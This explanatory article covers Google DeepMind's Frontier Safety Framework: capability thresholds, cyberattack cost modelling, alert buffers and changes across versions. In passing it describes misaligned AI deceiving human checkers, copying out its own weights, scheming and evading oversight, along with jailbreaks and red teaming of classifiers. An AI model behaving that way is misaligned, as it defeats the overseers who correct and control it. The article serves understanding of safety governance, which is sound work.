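# How Google identifies dangerous AI capabilities and restricts access to them

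## The idea of blocking access to dangerous capabilities

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Some of these models' abilities would also help someone break into a power company's network or grow a pathogen. Google's approach is to find out which dangerous capabilities a model has, then keep them from people who would use them to do harm. Since May 2024 it has published its rules for this in the Frontier Safety Framework, which covers only the most severe harms. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time.

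### How people reach a model

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that together determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Most users have no copy and instead use the Gemini app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The weights stay on Google's servers, and users receive only the model's answers. This lets Google intervene by training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring traffic, closing accounts, or asking users to prove who they are.

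Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe three ways an attacker could misuse a model in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind released in April 2025. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. An attacker can use the ordinary API, if necessary with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals) or by splitting a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and an attacker can use this to wear away the refusals. The worst case for the developer is that the attacker obtains the model's weights, because fine-tuning can then remove the safeguards and the company can no longer see the requests. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues,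 2025), the summary for general readers, gives the same reason for guarding the weights.

### Misuse, uplift and severe harm

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. A toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question, so a developer cannot always identify misuse from the question alone. In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current edition, misuse risk covers threat actors who exploit stolen models as well as those who exploit deployed ones.

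Societies limit deliberate harm fairly well, partly by stopping attacks and partly by deterring them with the threat of prison. Shah and colleagues argue that a capable AI model could weaken these protections by giving its user weapons expertise and something like a large workforce, helping the user escape surveillance, and reducing the need for accomplices. Police, regulators and other defensive institutions take time to adapt to such changes. Shah and colleagues are unsure about some of these effects, because AI may also help to catch people who try to hide.

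Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from the model, and its size depends on what the model is compared with. In version 3.1, Google compares it with a world without generative AI. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), it measured one of its cyberattack thresholds against the AI tools of 2024. The newer baseline is stricter because help that rival chatbots already give still counts as uplift. However, when Google later judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, version 3.1 allows it to consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them.

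Google has never specified exactly how much harm counts as "severe". Shah and colleagues call an incident severe if it is "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A fatal self-driving car crash does not qualify, because fatal crashes already happen regularly, while a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity clearly does. They write that the decision about everything in between belongs to society, not to Google DeepMind. Version 3.1 adds a lower tier of "significant" harm but gives no figure in deaths or money for either tier. Google has good reasons not to set a figure, but it has to judge severity each time it assesses a model, so in practice it makes a decision that its own researchers say belongs to society.

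Most misuse of AI falls outside this framework. When Shah and colleagues wrote their paper, most publicly known cases involved manipulated information, such as deepfakes that flattered political candidates or scam calls in an imitated voice. Google handles these under its other safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Google works with other developers, says this kind of framework suits risks where the model makes things worse than existing tools would, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to that harm, and the harm could be instant or irreversible.

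### Why misuse has a strategy of its own

Shah and colleagues sort the dangers of AI by who, if anyone, intends harm, because the remedy depends on it. The user is the adversary in misuse, while in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly acts against its developer's intent. For instance, the system might confidently give wrong answers that pass human checks, even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. Mistakes have no adversary. An AI agent running a power grid, for example, might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

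Vetting users and monitoring their requests does little to stop a model that works against its operators. For misalignment, the paper proposes better human oversight during training, backed by computer security that treats the model as an untrusted insider. For mistakes, it relies largely on ordinary safety engineering, and it describes severe harm from them as much less likely. It leaves structural risks aside because they often call for new norms or institutions that no single developer can supply.

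"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" acknowledges that misuse and misalignment can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy out its own weights. Google has also changed how it classifies one capability. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it listed the ability to speed up AI research as a misuse danger. Since version 3.0, it has treated that ability separately, as something that could contribute to several kinds of risk.

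### Preparing before the evidence is in

Shah and colleagues argue that developers of most technologies should "observe and mitigate", which means releasing in stages, watching for problems, and fixing those that appear. Restrictions imposed too early can sacrifice large benefits for little gain in safety. They give the example of American airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But severe harms have to be prevented before they happen even once. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation.

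This creates what the paper calls an evidence dilemma. Developers must build safeguards before they have clear evidence of the danger, but safeguards based on limited evidence may turn out to be unworkable, disproportionate or unnecessary. The paper focuses on risks that could follow from foreseeable improvements and defers more speculative ones, such as those of a superintelligence far beyond human ability, until there is more evidence. It also favors safeguards that developers can quickly add to current training methods, because it considers it plausible that very powerful systems will arrive by 2030.

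The middle course depends on an assumption the paper calls "approximate continuity", which is that capability will not leap if computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress may still be very fast, because those inputs could grow a lot in a short time. If the assumption holds, a model will show partial ability before full ability, so tests can give warning. If a model did leap from harmless to dangerous between two rounds of testing, the warning would come too late. The paper cites past AI progress as evidence against such jumps, which is reasonable evidence but doesn't guarantee that they won't happen.

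The early start gave Google about two and a half years to prepare. In May 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the risks as beyond the reach of models at the time. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues still read the early evidence as showing that frontier models did not meaningfully add to a bad actor's ability to cause severe harm. By December 2026, Google had said it could not rule out that its model Gemini 4 Argon had reached the framework's biological and cyber thresholds.

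### Test, restrict, attack

The misuse strategy in the April 2025 paper has three steps. Google first tests whether a model is capable of causing severe harm. If it is, Google adds safeguards. Finally, people try to break the safeguards, and Google sees how far they get.

Google uses capability tests to decide which models need heavy safeguards. These safeguards block some beneficial uses and slow development and release, so Shah and colleagues want them only where the danger justifies them. To set a threshold, researchers first work out how an attacker could do severe harm and how capable a model would have to be to make a difference. If a model does poorly on tasks that stand in for the dangerous work, they can argue that it cannot cause the harm and needs no special protection. That argument depends on how well the tasks represent that work and how hard testers try to draw out what the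 model can do.

Red teaming, which means attacking one's own defences to find their weak points, tests whether the safeguards are sufficient. The paper starts from the simple argument that if the company's own testers cannot get the model to cause a harmless stand-in for the real harm, outsiders cannot get it to cause the real harm. The paper calls this naive, because a determined attacker may put in far more effort than the testers do. Its approach therefore gives the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or deliberately loosened safeguards. The paper also calls for the red team to be separate from the people who built the defences, who may share the same blind spots.

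The red team starts with the written argument that the safeguards are good enough, picks an assumption the argument depends on, and looks for cases where that assumption fails. One assumption might be that a classifier (a small model that sorts requests) detects every question about the formulation step of a biological weapon. If the team finds questions the classifier misses, the developer must decide whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work. Red teaming can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but the paper describes turning that difficulty into an estimate of overall risk as an unsolved problem.

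The actual blocking happens at several points:

- **In training**, developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Removing the dangerous knowledge altogether would be better, but the techniques for it remain unreliable and may damage legitimate uses.
- **Monitoring** looks for attempts to reach a dangerous capability, so that the developer can stop an answer or switch the user to a weaker model.
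- **Access restrictions** reserve the capability for vetted people and purposes.
- **Security** keeps the weights from being stolen, since a thief escapes the other three.

Shah and colleagues also propose using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by patching the software of critical infrastructure before attackers have equally good tools. This doesn't block anyone's access, but it limits the damage if blocking fails.

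Google cannot fix one weakness of this strategy alone, because if another developer leaves its models unprotected, an attacker can use those instead. The strategy also assumes that dangerous capabilities arise in large models that a few developers control. If they came instead from a combination of parts that anyone could rebuild, protecting one part would achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild it without the safeguard.

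### From early tests to version 3.1

The idea is older than the 2025 paper. Shah and colleagues cite 2023 work by Toby Shevlane and others for their focus on severe risks. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published example tests of a model's ability to persuade people, carry out cyberattacks, spread copies of itself (self-proliferation) and reason about itself. According to Dragan, King and Dafoe, the team tried the tests on Google's best models, studied how to tell how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and asked expert forecasters to predict future capabilities.

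The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, described "Responsible Capability Scaling", in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and is prepared to pause if the safeguards are not in place. Google cited this paper when it issued version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It was the third frontier company to adopt such a framework, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

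Four days later, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and Google was among the 16 companies that signed. Under the voluntary text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Google released version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025, the week before the French summit, as Semafor reported in *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). By the end of that year, twelve developers had frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now uses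 such documents as a point of reference.

| Version | Date | Dangers covered | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research | First thresholds, with graded levels of safeguards |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack; cyberattack; AI research; AI that deceptively undermines human control | A recommended security level for each misuse threshold; a reviewed safety argument before general release; autonomy dropped as a separate domain |
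| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research; misalignment on an exploratory basis | Manipulation added; review extended to some large-scale use inside Google |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment combined | Lower thresholds for significant harm; stronger security recommended at the misuse thresholds |

The first edition of Google's Frontier Safety Framework was a pilot, which Google meant to have working by early 2025, before it expected the dangers to appear. The second tied thresholds more closely to protections. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the third covers more dangers and defines the thresholds more sharply. A later addition to that announcement says the lower thresholds in version 3.1 are meant to help Google spot less extreme risks sooner.

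Google's wording on what "blocking" requires has changed. In version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the highest grade of safeguard for a released model was "prevention of access", meaning high confidence that nobody could reach the capability. Google called the technical means for this an open research problem. Version 2.0 replaced the grades with a single review process, and version 3.1 calls for safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Shah and colleagues set a similarly modest goal of making access "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors.

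Google has also softened its commitment to pause development or release. In version 1.0, it said that if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put development or release on hold or adopt additional protocols. In version 2.0, the response "may involve" a hold. Version 3.1 has no such sentence and instead sets conditions that a model must meet before Google considers its risk acceptable for further development or release. However, Google has removed a condition on its own adherence. In version 2.0, it said its adherence might depend on whether other companies adopted similar protections. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) still states that safeguards work best when the whole industry applies them, but no longer makes Google's own conduct conditional on that.

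## From a possible harm to a capability threshold

Google sets a capability threshold by starting from a possible harm. Staff at Google DeepMind first list the risks that could come from the company's models, using internal catalogues of risk, in-house experts and outside research. They pick out the risks that could become significant or severe, write scenarios for them, and trace the main foreseeable paths from the model to the harm. They then look for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along those paths. That set defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

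The middle step in this process is threat modelling, which means describing concretely who could cause the harm, what steps they would take, and what the AI model would have to contribute. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact. Companies can then look for the stages where an attacker would need AI or gain a large advantage from it.

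A CCL is a minimal set of capabilities, so a model below it lacks something that the path to severe harm requires. Google therefore treats that model's risk as acceptable. A model that reaches a CCL may still cause no harm, since an attacker also needs materials, money and luck. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind called its CCLs conservative and said it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. Missing a path altogether is a more dangerous error than setting a threshold too low, because a model could enable severe harm through the missed path while below every threshold.

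Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that Google has much better evidence for some paths to harm than for others. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, staff found scenarios using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement, then roughly estimated harm to decide which scenarios mattered most. For manipulation, they started from 2024 work by El-Sayed and colleagues, which separates harm to a person's ability to decide freely from the economic, physical, psychological or social damage that follows. Google's framework counts only the resulting damage.

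Google made no numerical estimate for AI research because there is no history to base one on. Its staff worry that AI capable of such research could help malicious groups build dangerous models, make laboratories dependent on AI assistants that might subvert their work, destabilise relations between states, or speed up progress until institutions cannot keep up. They used their overall judgement to set the thresholds where stronger safeguards become necessary. For misalignment, they considered how a model might sabotage code, research or decisions, and concluded that to do this it would need basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human.

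### The thresholds in version 3.1

Version 3.1 contains five CCLs and two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). TCLs are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Several definitions refer to expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible outcomes.

| Domain | Threshold | A model reaches it if |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift level 1 (CCL) | it helps people with low to medium resources enough, in Google's reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale |
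| CBRN | Uplift TCL | it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm |
| Cyber | Uplift level 1 (CCL) | it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | Level 1, exploratory (CCL) | it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
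| AI research and misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | it understands its deployment and can evade basic oversight so well that, without added safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control |
| AI research and misalignment | Research acceleration level 1 (CCL) | people have used it to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate |
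| AI research and misalignment | Research automation level 1 (CCL) | it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost |

Google has no TCL for cyberattacks or manipulation, though it may add some. The framework also doesn't list the reference scenarios that both CBRN thresholds depend on, so an outsider cannot check whether Google chose the right ones.

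### What a cyberattack costs

Google's most detailed threat model covers cyberattacks, many of which investigators have reconstructed. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger is a sharp drop in the resources an attack requires. For example, an expert can take months to find a previously unknown software flaw. The need for this much work has largely limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups, and AI could remove that need.

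The Google DeepMind team proposes to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by repeatedly pricing the same basket of goods. To choose the attacks, the team studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident records from Google's threat intelligence staff and its security business Mandiant. They settled on seven types, including phishing, malware and attacks that exploit unknown flaws.

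They also split each attack into seven phases, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin:

1. **Reconnaissance:** the attacker studies the target.
2. **Weaponization:** the attacker builds the malicious software or other tools.
3. **Delivery:** the attacker gets the tools to the target, for example by email.
4. **Exploitation:** the attacker uses a flaw to break in.
5. **Installation:** the attacker secures a lasting foothold.
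6. **Command and control:** the attacker directs the compromised machines from outside.
7. **Actions on objectives:** the attacker steals the data, shuts down the system, or does whatever else the attack was for.

To find out which phases take the most time and money, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 13 high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet worm, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Ten offensive-security experts at Google each assessed two of the attacks, estimating how many days of work and how much direct spending it would take to repeat each phase. They assumed that a cyber expert of median skill at Google would do the work without AI.

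The experts gave ranges instead of single figures and rated their own confidence. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker would need, so that the original attackers' mistakes would not inflate the cost. Two experts covered seven of the attacks and compared their reasoning. One expert covered each of the other six, and a second commented anonymously. The team then priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's total cost a bottleneck.

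Weaponization accounted for 36% of the cost of an attack on average, reconnaissance for 19%, and actions on objectives for 18%. The other four phases made up about 28%. In major data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly. Rodriguez and colleagues used the bottlenecks to choose 50 hacking challenges for testing Gemini models.

In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind describes closely related work on more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years. One or two specialists per attack estimated the cost of each phase. Google then estimated how much of each phase foreseeable AI could automate, an estimate that is not in the earlier paper. It used the results to interpret its capability tests and to judge how well its safeguards would work. The report does not include the automation estimates.

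### From cost to expected harm

An invented example shows how to combine such estimates. Suppose an attack costs $400,000 without AI, and a new model automates part of most phases. If a phase costs *c* and the model automates a share *a* of it, the remaining cost is *c* × (1 − *a*). This slightly overstates the saving because it treats automated work as free.

| Phase (all figures invented) | Cost without AI | Share automated | Cost with AI |
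|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $80,000 | 50% | $40,000 |
| Weaponization | $160,000 | 70% | $48,000 |
| Delivery | $30,000 | 50% | $15,000 |
| Exploitation | $40,000 | 25% | $30,000 |
| Installation | $10,000 | 0% | $10,000 |
| Command and control | $20,000 | 40% | $12,000 |
| Actions on objectives | $60,000 | 25% | $45,000 |
| **Total** | **$400,000** | | **$200,000** |

The attack now costs half as much, and more than half of the saving comes from weaponization. Bottlenecks such as this one matter because a model that automated only installation, even perfectly, would save an attacker just 2.5%.

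Expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. Suppose attackers make two attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. Now suppose an AI model halves the cost of an attempt. If money was the only thing holding attackers back, attempts double to four a year and the expected harm rises by $200 million. If most attackers hold back because they fear arrest, attempts might rise only to an average of 2.2 a year, which adds $20 million. If attempts double but defenders use the same model to halve the attackers' chance of success, the expected harm stays at $200 million.

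The same cost saving can therefore add a lot of expected harm or none. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as costs change, but they do not estimate how many more attacks would follow. Their method works best for estimating the cost of past attacks, while Google's current threshold also depends on what people do once attacks cost less.

### How the definitions changed

Google did not always define its thresholds by expected harm. The table shows the main definitions in each version. They did not change between versions 3.0 and 3.1.

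| Danger | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or CBRN attack | Significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats, or an expert develop new ones | Significantly helps a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols, substantially increasing the ability to cause a mass-casualty event | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
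| Cyberattack | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations, or enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks | Drastically cuts the cost of attacks on weakly defended organisations, or cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Faster AI research | Could significantly speed up research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
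| Automated AI research | Could automate the whole process at a fraction of human labour costs | Can automate the whole process at a cost competitive with people using AI tools | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost |

The largest change came in version 3.0, when Google began to define its misuse thresholds by "additional expected harm at severe scale". It had mostly asked what a model could help someone do, and it now also asks how much harm would probably follow. The invented model above falls short of version 2.0's threshold, which required a tenfold cost reduction, to $40,000, because the last phase alone still costs $45,000. Under version 3.0, it could reach the threshold if enough attackers took advantage of the lower price. The new definition can also keep a capable model below the threshold, because a model that explains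 laboratory methods very well adds little expected harm if would-be attackers still fail to carry them out.

In the same update, Google began measuring cyber uplift against its stricter baseline, a world without generative AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explains that developers who compare each model only with earlier AI can treat growing danger as normal progress and gradually accept risks they would once have called intolerable.

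However, the new wording is harder to check. The definitions no longer include the tenfold cost reduction, the doubled rate of AI progress or the mass-casualty event. Outsiders could at least have argued about whether a model had cut costs tenfold. They have much less basis for judging whether a model meets the new test, which compares an estimate of expected harm that Google does not publish with a level of severity that it has not specified.

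Google also removed its separate thresholds for some dangers. Since version 2.0, it has had none for an expert who uses a model to develop a new biological threat. The current definition may still cover an expert with modest resources, but it does not mention new agents. Version 3.0 dropped the threshold for automated attacks on weakly defended organisations. While that threshold was in place, Google acknowledged that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, but warned that automation would make them much cheaper.

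The threshold for faster AI research changed more subtly. In the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the threshold if it "could" accelerate research. Under the current wording, people must already have used the model this way, so Google can't confirm that a model has reached the threshold until the acceleration has begun. Google has a reasonable case for relying on its own experience. It does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is a good guide to what the model can do. But safeguards that start when Google confirms the threshold has been reached would start late, so advance warning matters more for this danger than for the others.

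Google also changed its thresholds for models that might resist human control. Version 2.0 had two, which Google DeepMind kept only as illustrations in version 3.0. The lower one became the stealth and situational awareness TCL in version 3.1. Google dropped the higher one, which described a model that might undermine human control even while people monitored its outputs and written reasoning.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic compare

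In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Under its published criteria, OpenAI tracks a danger only if there is a plausible route to severe harm, the relevant ability can be measured, and people could not already achieve the same result without frontier AI. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to repair.

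Three areas meet these criteria. Each has a "High" threshold, where a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" one, where it creates a danger without precedent:

- **Biology and chemistry:** A model is High if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat without human help.
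- **Cybersecurity:** A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems on its own, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction.
- **AI self-improvement:** A model is High if it is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be several months in which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

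OpenAI therefore still has a threshold for experts who develop new biological threats, but it does not track manipulation as a danger. It lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for further research, whereas Google includes them in its CBRN thresholds.

OpenAI's definitions mostly describe tasks, which makes them easier to test directly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. However, skill at finding flaws does not show how much damage will follow, which Google's definition at least covers. OpenAI's thresholds may also change soon. Also in August, the company said it was rewriting the framework that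 contains them because models were approaching or reaching them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to publishing Risk Reports. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as a step towards communicating the overall risk from a company's models, and suggests that Google do something similar. Separate thresholds cannot show this overall risk, because a model might come close to several of them without reaching any.

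### How severe is "severe"?

Google chose not to specify what counts as severe, which makes the CCLs hard for others to apply. Outside reviewers ran into this problem when they examined a Google DeepMind argument that its models could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals of their own. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they report that the argument gave examples of severe harm but set no threshold for it, and did not classify harms by type, likelihood or ease of detection.

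The TCLs raise the same difficulty twice, because Google has to distinguish significant harm from both severe harm and lesser harm. The two CBRN thresholds differ mainly in whether they say "significant" or "severe", and the v3.1 commentary calls for Google to explain the distinction. It also calls the definition of the stealth TCL vague, and describes that TCL as arguably the most important one to get right.

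Published figures for the worst harms vary widely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) converts companies' cyber thresholds into expected harm per year and uses $1 billion as a reference point. That figure comes from California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. OpenAI's figure is more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI has a separate legal-compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

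The result can depend on whether a figure refers to one incident or to a year's expected harm. In the invented example, each successful attack does $1 billion of damage, while the model adds at most $200 million of expected harm a year. Each attack matches the Californian figure, but the yearly increase is only a fifth of it. Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" could mean that the total increase must be severe, or that the model must make individually severe attacks more likely. Many more models would meet the second definition. Google could specify which it means without deciding how many deaths or dollars count as severe.

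### Estimates from a handful of cases

The estimates behind the thresholds are also fragile. When Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the cost of actions on objectives across 13 attacks, SolarWinds alone raised the average from $16,500 to $525,000, even though cyber is the domain with the best records. For CBRN attacks, Google describes its estimates of harm as highly uncertain because historical data are lacking.

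Past attacks are also an imperfect guide to new ones. The experts estimated the cost of a skilled Google employee repeating known operations, so their figures show what AI might save someone who could already do the work. The figures do not measure how much AI might help a beginner who could not otherwise have attempted the attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises industry thresholds more generally for leaving unclear whether they concern novices or experts. Google's current cyber CCL has this problem because it does not specify a type of attacker, although version 1.0 specified an amateur.

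The cost study is still useful because its broad finding, that building the tools usually costs far more than installing them, does not depend on SolarWinds and gives testers a sensible place to concentrate. The finding offers much weaker support for a precise line between acceptable and severe risk. Other companies face the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging, even though all its members have identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

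### When a new definition lowers a rating

A developer that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them as its models get close. Google's 2025 CBRN ratings show why this is a concern. Under version 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, which is set below the CCL. Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, but later concluded that it had not. Google then adopted version 3.0, and under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold.

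Google replies that the new definitions track real harm better. Its Gemini 3 Pro report says the earlier method focused mainly on "model capability in isolation", while the new one more directly assesses the additional harm a model could cause in the world. When they announced version 3.0, Flynn and colleagues said they had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest safeguards. Google also kept its CBRN safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, despite the lower rating.

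The reply is plausible. If Google had simply wanted lower ratings, it would probably have made the cyber threshold harder to reach too, yet Gemini 3 Pro still reached the cyber alert threshold under version 3.0. A year later, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached both the biological and the cyber CCLs, so models can still trigger a warning under the newer definitions. But in the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google rates the model only under the new CBRN definition. If Google had also published a rating under the old one, readers could have seen how much of the change came from the model and how much from the wording.

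## How a model is tested for closeness to a threshold

Google uses a critical capability assessment to determine how close each model is to a CCL or TCL. The assessment centres on early warning evaluations, which are tests based on the threat models. Version 3.1 of the framework also allows for other evidence, including tests by outsiders, information that does not depend on the particular model, and lessons from monitoring released models. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective judgement.

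### When Google has to test

Google requires a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. In that case, the responsible governance body must find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

Google often updates a model after its first release, and it does not fully assess every update. Version 3.1 requires another assessment only if the update gives the model meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes that this improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable.

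Staff check for such changes after each round of post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. They look at the version's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on standard tests of general ability. They may also run shorter versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds. Google may apply the same checks to models behind the frontier, in case one needs a full assessment.

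Google compares each version of a model with the last one that went through a full assessment. If four updates each add four points to a benchmark score, no single update may look important, but the comparison for the fourth shows a gain of 16 points. Without this rule, a model could reach a threshold through small updates that never trigger a new assessment.

The second condition is recent. When Google DeepMind described its process for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, new capabilities or a material improvement were enough to require another assessment. The added condition avoids some unnecessary testing, since a model far below every threshold does not need new weapons tests just because it has become better at translation. But it also gives Google more discretion, because a materially stronger version can now skip the full assessment if Google believes its earlier reasoning still holds.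 General benchmarks could miss an improvement in one dangerous skill, so that belief is much more reliable when staff have also run the shorter danger tests, which are optional.

The line between a new model and a new version can also be unclear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro both as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series and as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Under version 3.1 of the framework, which came out two months later, a model like this would need a full assessment if Google counted it as a new frontier model. If Google counted it as an update, whether it needed a full assessment would depend on the two conditions.

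### The alert threshold and its buffer

Models improve between assessments, so a test that detected only models already at a CCL would often warn too late. Google therefore sets an alert threshold below each CCL to flag that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer.

Google has not published a formula for the buffer, and its alert thresholds may draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. A simple formula still shows how a buffer works:

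*alert level = CCL proxy score − expected growth before the next assessment − margin for error*

The CCL proxy score is the test score at which experts think a model would have reached the CCL. Suppose it is 80 out of 100, scores have been rising by 2 points a month, and the next assessment is six months away. The expected growth is then 12 points. If the testers also think their score could understate the model's true ability by up to 8 points, the alert level is 80 − 12 − 8 = 60.

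| Score (all figures invented) | Score plus margin for error | Score plus margin and growth | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63 | 75 | No alert |
| 65 | 73 | 85 | Alert: below the CCL now, but may reach it before the next assessment |
| 75 | 83 | 95 | Testers cannot rule out that the model is already at the CCL |

The buffer is only as reliable as the growth estimate. If progress speeds up to 4 points a month, a model would gain 24 points in six months, and Google would have to lower the alert level to 48. Alternatively, Google could test every three months and keep the alert level at 60. Version 3.1 provides for both responses when progress makes the buffer too small. Neither would help if a model's score jumped past the whole buffer at once, so the method assumes gradual progress, which Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity.

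When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL, consults experts as needed and draws up a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards. If Google finds that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, it may change the alert threshold instead.

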